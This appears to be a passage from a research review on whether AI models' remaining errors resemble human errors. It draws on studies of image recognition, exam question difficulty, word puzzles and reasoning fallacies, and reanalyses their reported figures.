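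The ten original volunteers averaged 71.9%, and 34 of the 45 models scored higher. Ignoring margins of error, four of those 34 also had kappas at or above the human-human ceiling of 0.489: Claude Opus 4.6 (0.59), GPT-5.4 (0.54), GPT-5.5 (0.51) and GPT-5.4 Pro (0.49). The median kappa of the other 30 was 78% of the ceiling. Kappa did not consistently rise or fall with newer versions. It was 0.43, 0.59, 0.33 and 0.39 for Claude Opus 4.5 through 4.8, but rose slightly from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. With only 80 images, many of these differences could be noise.

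Athreya and Malladi conclude that accuracy and human-likeness are different properties. In support, they argue that a model's accuracy only fixes its average score, so that accuracy and kappa are "free to vary independently". This is not quite right, as a rearrangement of their own formula shows:

kappa = 2 × model's error rate × (people's accuracy overall − people's accuracy on the images the model missed) / (1 − expected agreement)

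The model's error rate is one of the factors in kappa, so kappa must approach zero as the errors disappear. Even if nobody recognised any of the images a model missed, which is the most humanlike pattern of errors possible, its kappa with these volunteers would be at most 0.62 at 85% accuracy and at most 0.24 at 95%. A model with accuracy above about 89% could not reach the ceiling. The most accurate of the 30 models tested scored 85%, so this limit alone did not put any of them below the ceiling, but it did lower the kappa that any given degree of overlap would produce.

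The same formula also gives the simpler measure, how often people fail on the images a model misses. The last two columns of the table follow from the accuracies and kappas that Athreya and Malladi report.

| System | Accuracy | Kappa with people | Highest possible kappa at that accuracy | People's error rate on the images it missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average volunteer | 72% | 0.49 | 1.00 | 63% |
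| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 0.59 | 0.85 | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85% | 0.49 | 0.62 | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 0.37 | 0.66 | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 0.32 | 0.70 | 61% |
| ViT-B/16, an image classifier | 76% | 0.22 | 0.89 | 46% |

People failed on 28% of the silhouettes, but on those that one volunteer missed, another volunteer failed about 63% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's kappa is only three-quarters of the ceiling, yet people did slightly worse on the images it missed than on those another person missed. Its kappa is low mainly because it got many of the other hard images right. For each of the 21 commercial models that beat the volunteers' accuracy, people failed between about 60% and 85% of the time on the images the model missed, so most of these models' errors on this task were on images that people also found hard. The image classifier differs more clearly from people, who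 gave correct answers more than half the time on the images it missed.

These percentages are rough, because each of the 21 models made only 11 to 20 errors. The result may also be specific to silhouettes. Athreya and Malladi tested the models on three other visual tasks, such as picking the odd one out of three colours. A model that behaved like people on one task often didn't on another. When the models were ranked by how closely they matched people on each task, the correlations between the rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.62.

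### Images designed to make models disagree

Silhouettes are difficult because they leave information out. Researchers can also search for images on which a model and people will disagree. The best-known examples are adversarial images, in which a change too small for a person to notice makes a network give a different answer. Adversarial training makes a network resistant to such changes by training it on altered images. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether adversarial training also leads a network to categorize things as people do.

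They compared four of these robust classifiers two at a time. A search program repeatedly adjusted the input to an image generator until one classifier was confident that the picture showed, for example, a lion, and the other was equally confident that it showed a race car. This produced 1,008 images. Sixty volunteers then chose between the two categories, with ten people judging each image and no time limit.

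Each classifier agreed with people 49% to 51% of the time on the images designed around it, as often as guessing would. The other volunteers' majority choice predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time, so the volunteers were not guessing. Even on images where all ten volunteers agreed, the classifiers matched them only 45% to 55% of the time.

Part of this apparent failure is built into the design. The two classifiers always give opposite answers, so a person who agrees with one disagrees with the other. The average over the four therefore has to be 50%, even on images where people were unanimous. But the design did not prevent one classifier from doing much better than the rest, and none did. Reznik and colleagues simulated a classifier that matched human categories, and it agreed with people about 86% to 88% of the time.

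Stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual volunteers 67% of the time on average, while volunteers agreed with each other 81% of the time. The experiment's design did not guarantee this gap. Classifiers that were more accurate or more resistant to attack did not agree with people significantly more.

These are alien errors in the full sense, since the classifiers chose categories that people confidently rejected. But the search program kept only images on which good classifiers disagreed, so the experiment can't show how often such errors would occur on images that weren't designed to make classifiers disagree. The four classifiers were also only 71% to 80% accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so many of their errors there would not be residual errors.

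### The mistakes left on ordinary photographs

A more direct approach is to examine every mistake an accurate model still makes on unaltered photographs. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, did this at Google for a model that appeared to be right on 96.3% of about 20,000 ImageNet photographs. The answer key already allowed for photographs with more than one correct label. Five reviewers examined all 676 apparent mistakes and discussed any new answer they disagreed on.

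In 298 of the cases scored as errors, or 44%, the reviewers did not find a clear mistake. The model's answer was correct or debatable, or the answer key was faulty. The paper's title refers to a photograph labelled "dough" that the model had called a bagel, which was reasonable because it showed a bagel before baking. In another case, the reviewers confirmed that a yellow car was a taxi by identifying a bridge in the background and looking up what taxis in that city look like.

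The reviewers judged 41% of the 378 real mistakes to be major, meaning that a person who understood the categories would find the answer obviously wrong. In one, the model called pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle. The others were subtler, such as confusing two breeds of large white dog. The major mistakes involved about 155 photographs, less than 1% of all the photographs.

The team then examined a more accurate model, which made 249 real mistakes, about 89 of them (36%) obvious. The number of obvious mistakes had therefore fallen by more than 40%, but their share of all mistakes had fallen only from 41% to 36%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Vasudevan and colleagues found no evidence that stronger models fix the obvious mistakes first, and the results suggest that these were disappearing at about the same rate as the subtle ones. Nor do the results suggest that obvious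 mistakes are permanent. The team collected 68 that at least three of four strong models had made, and another model then got 42 of these photographs right.

The audit also compares the models with the best of five human experts on 1,000 of the photographs. The expert got 97.4% right, and the two models got 97.8% and 98.6%. The models led because they did better on plants and animals, scoring 97.4% and 98.4% against the expert's 95.4%. On objects, the expert scored 99.0% and the models 98.1% and 98.8%. The expert's errors were concentrated on species and breeds, which people find difficult, while the models' errors were spread more evenly. We would expect this pattern if models improve most on cases that people find hard. But the expert's lead on objects amounts to only about one to five photographs, so it is weak evidence.

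The reviewers decided whether a mistake was obvious after seeing both the model's answer and the label. They didn't measure how often people would make the same mistake, so their figures can't be turned into a kappa. Their judgments may still be more useful to someone who checks AI work, because they suggest that anyone who looked at the photograph could easily spot about two in five of these models' mistakes.

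*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) compares human descriptions of whole scenes with those of image-describing models from the past decade. The newest models, which are built on large language models, made fewer errors of every type, including overlooked, misidentified and invented objects. The only type that remained significant was "spatial dependence", in which a model's description relies on different parts of the image than a person's does. This suggests that a model can describe most scenes correctly and still base its description on something a person would ignore.

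### From altered images to ordinary use

Altered images can reveal differences between people and networks that high accuracy on the original images conceals. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, trained a network to tell closed outlines from open ones. It was right 99.95% of the time, compared with 88% for people. When the researchers changed the thickness or colour of the lines, the network's accuracy fell almost to chance. People had no such trouble when the lines were white instead of black.

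Such comparisons can also produce differences that aren't real. In another of their case studies, Funke and colleagues re-examined a published difference between how people and networks recognize objects, and it disappeared when they made the conditions more equal. Viewing time is one condition to consider, since a network has no equivalent of a 200-millisecond glimpse. Geirhos and colleagues showed people each image only briefly to make the comparison fairer, because many networks process an image in a single pass and people can do more than that if they look for longer. They acknowledge that people might do better with more time.

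In most of these experiments, an image counts as hard for humans if people misjudge it after a glimpse. A reviewer checking a model's answer may find the same image easy if they can study it for ten seconds. The commercial models' errors on silhouettes were human-like in that they fell on images people get wrong at a glance, but a careful reviewer might still catch them. High error consistency in these experiments is evidence about which images cause difficulty, but only weak evidence about which errors a person with time to look would miss.

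Altered images also can't show how common each kind of error is in practice, because the researchers choose the alterations and their strength. Mild distortions are probably the better guide. Xu, Dickens and colleagues suggest that they mostly cause people to fail on images that were already slightly ambiguous, whereas severe ones make errors depend more on the individual observer. But a hospital or an insurer that uses a model on clear photographs would learn more from an audit of the model's mistakes on those photographs, like the one Vasudevan and colleagues carried out. The models in that audit date from 2022 and only named objects. Current models also have to count, compare and read what is in a picture, as in the question about the coffee mugs, and success at naming objects is weak evidence of how well they will do these tasks.

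## Test questions ranked by how hard people find them

Exam questions test many more skills than naming objects, and examiners often know which questions people find hard. If a model fails where people do, it should almost never fail on the easiest questions and should fail more often as they get harder. Most studies find some increase, but their results differ on how closely difficulty for models follows difficulty for people and on how many errors models make on the easiest questions.

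### Errors on easy questions in 2024

The best-known evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on five kinds of task. For each task, they looked for a feature that matched people's sense of difficulty. They used the number of carried digits for addition, the number of letters for anagrams, and how little known the place was for questions about the largest city near a named place. For tasks such as reformatting text, they combined the length of the text with the amount of change needed. The science questions already had human difficulty ratings.

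Survey respondents estimated how likely an average person would be to fail each question, and their answers were used to put all five tasks on one difficulty scale from 0 to 100. Unscrambling "efe" into a word scores 18, adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores 35, and one graduate-level chemistry question scores almost 100. Every model received every question in 15 wordings.

Models were less accurate on questions expected to be harder, except for BLOOM models on addition. Models still made errors on the easiest questions, where no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor, GPT-3.5-turbo, mainly on medium and hard questions. It showed no clear gain on easy ones except in science, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. GPT-4 hardly ever declined to answer, so nearly all its failures were wrong answers.

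If later models had continued this way, a growing share of their remaining errors would be on easy questions. But "easiest" here means easiest within each task. The paper's three example geography questions have expected failure rates between 92% and almost 100%, so people might also get the easiest geography questions wrong. The short anagrams are better evidence, because people expected to solve most of them and the GPT models still failed on some. The scale is also based on how often people, mostly non-experts, expected failure, which may differ from how often they would actually fail.

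In a follow-up note, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues give dozens of examples of unreliable answers, including errors on easy questions, from four later models: o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The examples, which they call anecdotal, show that models after GPT-4 still made such errors, but not how often. Nobody appears to have rerun the full experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, so evidence about newer models has to come from studies that use different questions and measures of difficulty.

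### Why correlations can look high or low

Many later studies report a correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for models, but its size depends heavily on whether researchers compare single questions or averages. *RIDE* grouped 2,000 mathematics questions by rated difficulty, calculated the mean accuracy of 35 models at each level, and found a correlation of −0.52 between difficulty and mean accuracy. There were apparently ten levels, and a correlation of that size among ten points is not statistically significant. Across individual questions, the correlation between rated difficulty and the models' error rate was 0.34. With 2,000 questions, this is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the relationship is weak.

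Averaging over groups of questions usually strengthens a correlation because the peculiarities of single questions cancel out. Zhou and colleagues reported high correlations, but they also compared groups of questions, with 30 groups for each task. If a model's failure rate rose steadily from 2% on the easiest questions to 20% on the hardest, the correlation between difficulty and failure across 30 large groups would be close to 1. Across single questions, each tried once, it would be only about 0.17, because the model would get most questions right at every level. An accurate model can therefore show a low correlation even when its failure rate rises tenfold. Failure rates at each level of difficulty are more useful for studying the errors such a model still makes.

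Pooling many models reduces this problem but doesn't guarantee a high correlation. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) applied item response theory to public leaderboard results to estimate how hard each question in six benchmarks was for models. Each benchmark had results from between 4,354 and 5,870 models. They compared these estimates with question length, answer length, number of reasoning steps, school grade, expert ratings and two classifications of the thinking a question requires, though not every benchmark had all of these.

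Most of the correlations with difficulty were close to zero. The highest were 0.56, for answer length in a set of competition mathematics problems, and 0.49, for the number of reasoning steps in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Neither result held on other benchmarks. The correlation was −0.08 for the number of steps in the competition problems and −0.28 for answer length on a broad knowledge exam.

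Kordi and colleagues conclude that what makes a question hard for language models differs from what people consider hard. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because none of their measures of human difficulty records how often people fail. The measures also don't consistently agree, so they can't all be good.

### Studies that count people's mistakes

The daily Spelling Bee in the New York Times provides much better human data. Players get seven letters and list as many words as they can, each of which must include one required letter. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) tested models on 58 of these puzzles, for which the newspaper reports how many of 10,000 players found each word. The correlation between human and model difficulty was 0.28 to 0.30 for four open Qwen3 models of different sizes. It was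 0.42 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-5-mini, which also found far more words.

This suggests that stronger models have a more human-like pattern of difficulty, but differences in accuracy may explain part of the gap. The best Qwen3 setup found only 23% of the words, while the best GPT-5-mini setup found 68%. If each word is counted as either found or missed, the correlation could reach at most about 0.73 for Qwen3 and 0.81 for GPT-5-mini.

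The models also missed some words that most players found. About 91% of players found "data", but 94% of the models' attempts missed it. Other examples were "papa", "ammo" and "illicit". Tuck and Verma suggest that models rely too much on which letter patterns are common. Their miss rates pool 39 setups, 30 of them Qwen3, so the rates could mostly reflect the weaker models. However, weaker models can't fully explain the miss rate for "data". The word appeared in five puzzles, so the 39 setups made 195 attempts, of which about 12 succeeded. Even if all of those successes came from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, these two models would still have missed the word in about 33 of their 45 attempts.

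These are mild alien errors, since leaving a word off a list is different from giving a wrong answer. Players could also use hints, including a table of how many words remained for each starting letter, but the models had no hints.

School and professional exams are closer to the work people give to models. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used four sets of questions with difficulty levels from tests on real students. One set had 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam, each tried by more than 300 medical students, and another had 793 English reading questions from Cambridge. The other two came from the SAT, a US college admission test. The researchers had 21 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, answer the questions, then estimated how hard each question was for the models as a group. The correlation between difficulty for the models and difficulty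 for students was 0.13 on the medical exam, 0.30 on SAT reading and writing, 0.31 on the Cambridge questions and 0.39 on SAT mathematics.

These figures seem to be low mainly because many questions that students found hard were easy for the models. On the medical exam, over 90% of the models correctly answered 70% of the questions in the hardest third for students and about 78% of the rest, so difficulty for students made little difference. On the Cambridge questions, those shares were 22% and about 42%, so it mattered more.

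Very few questions that were easy for people were hard for the models. Li and colleagues took the third of questions that people found easiest and counted those that fewer than half of the models got right. There were none on the medical exam or in SAT reading and writing, 0.4% on the Cambridge questions and 1.3% in SAT mathematics. A low correlation between human and model difficulty is therefore poor evidence that models make errors humans would not expect, because it can arise simply from models doing well on questions that people find hard.

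However, this count only includes questions that most of the models got wrong. GPT-5 got about 5% of the medical questions wrong, and the paper doesn't report whether students found those questions easy. Even an easy exam question also tests something a student has studied, whereas the coffee mug question in Kelly and colleagues' test requires only looking and counting.

### Three meanings of human difficulty

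These studies use "human difficulty" to mean measured error rates, experts' ratings, or proxies such as length or the number of steps. Zhou and colleagues built their scale from proxies, which they adjusted to match people's expectations. The table lists correlations between human and model difficulty across individual questions (or words, in the Spelling Bee). Throughout, a positive correlation means that questions that are harder for people also tend to be harder for models.

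| Study | Measure of human difficulty | Correlation with difficulty for models |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, medical exam | Students' measured errors | 0.13 |
| Li and colleagues, Cambridge reading | Students' measured errors | 0.31 |
| Li and colleagues, two SAT sets | Easy, medium or hard, from tests on students | 0.30 and 0.39 |
| Tuck and Verma | Share of players who missed each word | 0.28 to 0.42 |
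| *RIDE* | Ratings on a scale for competition problems | 0.34 |
| Kordi and colleagues | Answer length, number of steps | −0.28 to 0.56 |

The choice of measure explains part of the disagreement. Proxies for human difficulty give erratic and sometimes negative correlations, while every correlation based on measured errors is positive. But measured errors don't produce much higher correlations, so poor measures of human difficulty don't seem to be the main reason the correlations are low. The lowest figure based on measured errors comes from the medical exam, which has some of the best human data. Over 90% of the models got three-quarters of the questions right on that exam, which left little variation in difficulty to correlate.

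Expert ratings can reasonably substitute for measured errors, at least when the ratings are coarse. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) compares expert labels of easy, medium and hard with pupils' results on mathematics questions from a US national assessment. Across grade levels, pupils did better on questions labelled easy than on those labelled hard. The ratings in *RIDE* are less certain, because researchers sometimes have language models apply the competition scale.

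Another possible measure of difficulty is how often experts disagree. Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, combined 890 results from studies in which language models marked children's short answers. Hardy treated an exam question as hard to mark if human markers often disagreed about the scores. Human disagreement had no detectable effect on how well the models did, and they did worst on some of the questions that people marked most consistently. But all 890 results concern the same ten exam questions, so the analysis could have missed even a fairly strong relationship.

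### A model's errors and its estimates of difficulty

Collecting human error rates is expensive, so researchers have tried asking models how hard a question would be for students. This tests what a model knows about students, not where the model itself fails. Li and colleagues gave each model the question and the correct answer and asked it to estimate the difficulty. On average, the estimates correlated with real difficulty at 0.28. GPT-5 answered more questions correctly than GPT-4.1, but its estimates were worse, correlating at 0.34 compared with 0.44. The models tended to underestimate the difficulty, and their estimates agreed more with each other than with the students' results.

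The paper reports that the models' own errors match what students find difficult even less well than the models' estimates do, but its figures don't show this clearly. The four correlations based on errors average 0.28, the same as those based on estimates, so errors do worse only than the better estimators.

Models' predictions were even less accurate on the US national assessment. *Take Out Your Calculators* found correlations of −0.14 to 0.14 between models' predictions and pupils' actual success rates, and GPT-4o did little better in a separate test. If a study used such predictions to measure how hard people find questions, wrong predictions alone could make models' errors look unlike people's.

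The estimates are also a poor guide to the model's own mistakes. When a question that a model got wrong was compared with one that it got right, the model had rated the one it got wrong as harder for students 56% of the time, on average across the 21 models. For GPT-5 the figure was 67%, and chance would give 50%. Someone who checks only the answers to questions that the model rates as difficult for students would miss many of its errors. Asking a model how confident it is in its own answer might work better, but this experiment didn't test that.

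### Two hundred Dutch word puzzles

In *The Shared Word* (November 2026), van Noord and Voors wrote puzzles with three clues that all lead to one Dutch word, and tested both people and AI models, including a recent one, on them. For example, the clues for "advocaat" describe a football coach, an alcoholic drink made with egg, and a lawyer. Nine native Dutch speakers took part, and three of them attempted each of the 200 test puzzles. They got 54% of their answers right. Each model saw every puzzle six times, once for each order of the clues, for a total of 1,200 attempts per model.

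The table groups the puzzles by how many of the three people solved them. The last column, calculated from the published results, shows how often people fail on the puzzles a model misses, which is the simpler measure described earlier. Both GPT-5.6 models ran at their highest reasoning setting.

| Model | All 200 puzzles | Solved by nobody (43) | Solved by one person (47) | Solved by two (53) | Solved by all three (57) | People's failure rate on the puzzles it missed |
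|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 39.3% | 21.3% | 33.3% | 41.5% | 55.8% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.2% | 31.4% | 50.0% | 68.6% | 78.9% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.0% | 63.2% | 72.0% | 82.7% | 93.3% | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8% | 72.5% | 90.4% | 93.4% | 95.3% | 71% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, solved most of the puzzles that all three people had failed, but it still failed more often on puzzles that people found harder. It failed on 27.5% of attempts at these hardest puzzles and 4.7% of attempts at the easiest. Just over half of Sol's errors were in the hardest group, which contains about a fifth of the puzzles. The easiest group is larger but accounts for only 12% of the errors.

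On this task, the stronger a model was, the more its errors fell on puzzles that people also missed. People failed on 46% of all the puzzles and on 71% of those that Sol missed. When one person missed a puzzle, each of the other two failed about 64% of the time. Sol's errors were therefore at least as concentrated on puzzles that people find hard as a typical person's errors were. However, Sol's errors add up to only about 22 puzzles, so the difference between 71% and 64% could be chance.

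In the same data, Sol made about 78% fewer errors than GPT-4.1 on the easiest puzzles and about 60% fewer on the hardest, so the share of errors on easy puzzles fell slightly. Accuracy rose by 41 percentage points on the hardest puzzles and by only 16 on the easiest, because GPT-4.1 was already right on 79% of attempts at the easiest and had only 21 points left to gain. Taken alone, those accuracy gains could support a headline like the one about GPT-4, that the newer model improved mainly on hard cases. Whether GPT-4's errors shifted towards easy questions depends on how many errors were left to fix there. Zhou and colleagues found no clear gain at the easy end, which suggests that the errors did shift, at least on some tasks.

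The puzzles are less informative about very easy cases. Van Noord and Voors removed puzzles that a single clue would give away, so the set contains few that almost anyone could solve. Three attempts also give only a rough measure of difficulty, so some puzzles in the easiest group may not be easy. Sol failed about 16 of 342 attempts in that group. The paper doesn't report whether it missed a few puzzles in every order or many puzzles once, so it's unclear how many of these failures could be detected by asking again.

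People and models both did better when the answer was a common word or had a frequently viewed Wikipedia page. The researchers found no single reason why Sol could solve puzzles that nobody else could. It may have a better memory for words and what they refer to. The puzzles came from Dutch Wikipedia, and a simple search program with access to the original descriptions solved 69% of them. When people failed, it was often because they couldn't think of any answer. The better of the two people who attempted every puzzle had 79 answers initially marked wrong, and 47 of those were blank.

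Those blanks are an important difference for someone checking the answers, because a blank shows that the person didn't know. Sol left seven puzzles unanswered because it ran out of room while reasoning, but 16 of its wrong answers fitted one or two of the three clues. The person gave 31 such answers, so the type of mistake is recognisably human. The study doesn't report how often people and models chose the same wrong word, so it doesn't show whether the same false leads mislead both.

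### When the answer key is wrong

Van Noord and Voors first marked 28 of Sol's answers wrong, but three turned out to be correct alternatives. They added these three to the answer key and rescored every model.

Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, found the same problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They used results from 5,000 models to estimate how hard each question was, then had another model propose explanations for the differences and tested these on new questions. Most of the successful explanations would also apply to children. Questions were harder if they required several linked calculations, or if the solver had to work out a rate or percentage instead of applying a given one.

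The largest effect, however, came from mistakes in the answer key. These affected about 1% of the questions tested, probably two or so, but made them appear 3.7 logits harder. A model with a 98% chance of being marked right on an ordinary question would have about a 55% chance on one with a faulty key. If 1% of a test has a faulty key and a model scores 98%, up to half of its apparent errors could be correct answers. Many would look like mistakes humans wouldn't make, because the model seems to have missed easy questions for no reason. Researchers need to check each error on an easy question by hand before counting it as evidence about a strong model.

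## Reasoning and language problems known to mislead people

Exam results usually record only whether each answer was right, so they rarely show whether a model makes the same mistakes as people. Psychologists know many problems on which people tend to give one particular wrong answer. Researchers can give a model these problems and check what share of its wrong answers match the human one. If models' errors become more like people's as the models get stronger, that share should grow.

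### The card problem

One such problem describes a card game in which either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. Sally has a king. Does it follow that Mary has an ace? About 60% of people accept that it does, according to *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025).

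It doesn't follow that Mary has an ace. Suppose that John has a queen, Bill has a jack, Sally has a king and Mary has no ace. The either/or statement is true because the part about John is true, and Sally has a king, so everything in the problem holds. It also holds if "or" means "one or the other but not both", because the part about Mary is false.

The erotetic theory of reasoning (from the Greek for "question") explains the mistake as a shortcut. People treat the either/or statement as a question about which situation is true, the one where Mary has an ace and someone has a king, or the one where John has a queen and someone has a jack. They then treat "Sally has a king" as the answer. Only the first situation includes a king, so they drop the second and conclude that Mary has an ace.

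People can avoid the mistake by first asking whether Sally might also have a king in John's situation. She might, so her king no longer rules that situation out. In the theory, a conclusion is in "erotetic equilibrium" if no further question of this kind would overturn it, and Koralus has proved that reasoning that reaches this equilibrium meets the standards of classical logic.

The same shortcut often gives the right answer. Nearly everyone who is told that if there is an ace there is also a king, and that there is an ace, correctly concludes that there is a king. The theory also predicts that order matters, because a statement can't answer a question that hasn't been raised yet. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica report that people make the mistake less often on a similar card problem when the simple statement comes first.

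### From 61 problems to 383

In Koralus and Wang-Maścianica's 2023 test, GPT-4 gave more correct answers than GPT-3 (64% versus 56%) but also committed more of the predicted fallacies (34% of answers versus 18%). Unless some answers counted as both correct and fallacious, these fallacies made up about two-fifths of GPT-3's wrong answers and nearly all of GPT-4's. But the test had only 61 problems, some of them famous, and all the models came from OpenAI.

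Richardson and colleagues, including Koralus, built a larger test. They wrote software that applies the theory mechanically, used it to make random changes to textbook problems, and kept only the 383 new problems for which the theory predicts a fallacy. Each had an invented setting, such as an alchemist studying the properties of "cosmic dust", so that models could not rely on memory or general knowledge. They asked the models what, if anything, followed, and told them that perhaps nothing did.

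The researchers gave the problems to 38 models and compared the results with scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two models. Models with higher Arena scores tended to have a larger share of wrong answers that matched a predicted fallacy (rank correlation 0.36, p = 0.0265). The relationship also appeared when the researchers measured capability by training compute (19 models) or by a set of benchmarks (nine models). The share of problems a model got right had no relation to its Arena score. The average model got 40.6% right, and individual models ranged from 18.6% to 91.7%.

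Richardson and colleagues also reversed the order of the premises in problems that had produced fallacies. Depending on the model, between 20% and 88% of the fallacious answers became correct, and the change was statistically significant for 27 of the 38 models. Premise order affects people similarly. Some answers might have changed even if the researchers had asked again in the original order, so the true effect of order may be smaller.

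### How strong the evidence is

A correlation of 0.36 is modest. In a random pair of the 38 models, the one with the higher Arena score would have the larger share of human-like errors roughly 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no relationship. Many of the models are successive versions from the same company, so they provide less evidence than 38 unrelated models would.

The result also depends on counting fallacies as a share of errors. As a share of all answers, fallacies had no significant relationship with the Arena score, and their rate varied widely among models with similar scores. The paper's percentages and test statistics imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash committed about 110 of the predicted fallacies, GPT-4.5 about 25, and o1-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, only two.

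The average model got about 60% of the problems wrong, so these were mostly not residual errors. The researchers chose every problem because it invites a fallacy, so the test can't show how often models commit such fallacies in ordinary use. Stronger models were not correct more often, but this is weak evidence that they reason no better, because any conclusion that followed from the premises counted as correct. A model could pass by repeating a premise.

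Nobody tested the 383 problems on people. The models' errors matched those a theory predicts people would make, and other experiments support the theory, but it could be wrong about some of these problems. The models date from early 2025 or before, and those that reason before answering could use at most 2,400 tokens (words or pieces of words) for reasoning. Current models often reason for much longer.

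### Errors that remain when a model is nearly perfect

Stronger models seem less prone to belief bias, the human tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. For example, someone told that anything with an engine needs oil, and that cars need oil, may agree that cars must therefore have engines. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) tested 14 models on 160 short arguments. On average, accuracy was 10.8 percentage points lower when logic and belief conflicted than when they agreed. The gap tended to shrink as accuracy rose, and it was below two points for the four most accurate models. Poddar and colleagues suggest that the best models are coming to work more like formal logic engines than like human reasoners.

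However, the gap has to shrink as errors disappear, just as kappa does. The last column of the table, calculated from the published accuracies, shows where the remaining errors fell.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when logic and belief agree | Accuracy when they conflict | Share of errors on conflicting arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51.9% | 62.0% | 41.2% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.4% | 61.7% | 75.4% | 38% |
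| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.8% | 85.3% | 53.6% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.8% | 99.7% | 91.8% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.3% | 100.0% | 98.6% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.5% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 66% |

Among the six models with more than 95% accuracy, an average of 89% of errors were on conflicting arguments, compared with 62% among the other eight. So the bias had almost no effect on the accuracy of the more accurate models, but it accounted for a larger share of their errors.

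Part of this shift comes from how Poddar and colleagues labelled the arguments. Half of the 160 used made-up words such as "blargs", and they counted the conclusions of these arguments as unbelievable. As a result, 58 of the 76 valid arguments count as conflicting. The best models erred almost entirely by rejecting valid arguments, and a model that rejected valid arguments at random would make 76% of its errors on conflicting ones. DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made well over 76% of their errors on conflicting arguments, but GPT-OSS-20B did not.

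### The same difficulty but a different mistake

In the Wason selection task, people see four cards showing, for example, 7, 8, D and d, and are given the rule "If a card has an odd number on one side, it has an uppercase letter on the other." They must choose the cards that could break the rule. The answer is 7 and d, but fewer than 10% of people get it right, and many choose 7 and D. People do better when the rule is about a duty, such as "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves."

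*Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on 80 problems about duties and 80 abstract ones. All nine did better on the problems about duties, as people do. The largest reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, solved every problem about duties but only 70% of the abstract ones.

Abe and colleagues found that the stronger models had human-like difficulty, but their errors differed from the usual human one. People tend to choose the cards that the rule names, even when the rule contains the word "not". Several models that answered without reasoning first showed a similar habit. On the abstract problems, however, when the four reasoning models wrongly chose a card, it was more often one that the rule didn't name.

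Whether newer models answer more like people also depends on whether the question has a right answer. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested models from 2023 and 2024 on questions that people are known to answer irrationally. On questions about preferences, such as choosing between gambles, newer models answered more like people. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of the six questions and Claude 3 Opus to four. On questions about beliefs, where statistics determines the answer, newer models were more often right. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two out of ten correctly and Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten.

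A much larger comparison supports part of this pattern. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 50 models through 258 psychology experiments and found that larger and newer models matched people's average judgments better. The best model reached an R² of 0.59 on text experiments, where 1 would be a perfect match and people's own data reach 0.93. But many of these experiments ask for judgments with no right answer, such as who deserves blame for an accident, so growing agreement with people on them doesn't mean that models increasingly share people's errors.

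### Famous problems and new versions of them

Well-known problems can make a model look less prone to human fallacies than it is. The conjunction fallacy is the belief that two things together are more likely than one of them alone, for example that a woman is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a specialised model that makes quick choices for other software. Jev answered the original problem correctly all 500 times, but on an adapted version that tested the same rule of probability, it was wrong all 500 times, with an average confidence of about 95%.

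The adapted version might have been unusually hard for Jev, so Imperatrice and colleagues wrote 30 such problems and collected another 15,000 answers. Jev committed the fallacy in 54% of those answers. Jev is built for speed, so these results are weak evidence about leading chatbots, but the 500 identical errors show that a human-like fallacy can be completely consistent. Neither repeating the question nor checking Jev's stated confidence would have revealed the error.

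### Whether longer reasoning removes the biases

Psychologists often attribute biases to quick, intuitive thinking, which suggests that models should become less biased when they reason for longer. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested this on seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, using 30 business decisions, each in two versions that differed only in a detail that shouldn't affect the choice. Reasoning models were no less biased than similar models that answered directly, and no model became reliably less biased as it reasoned for longer.

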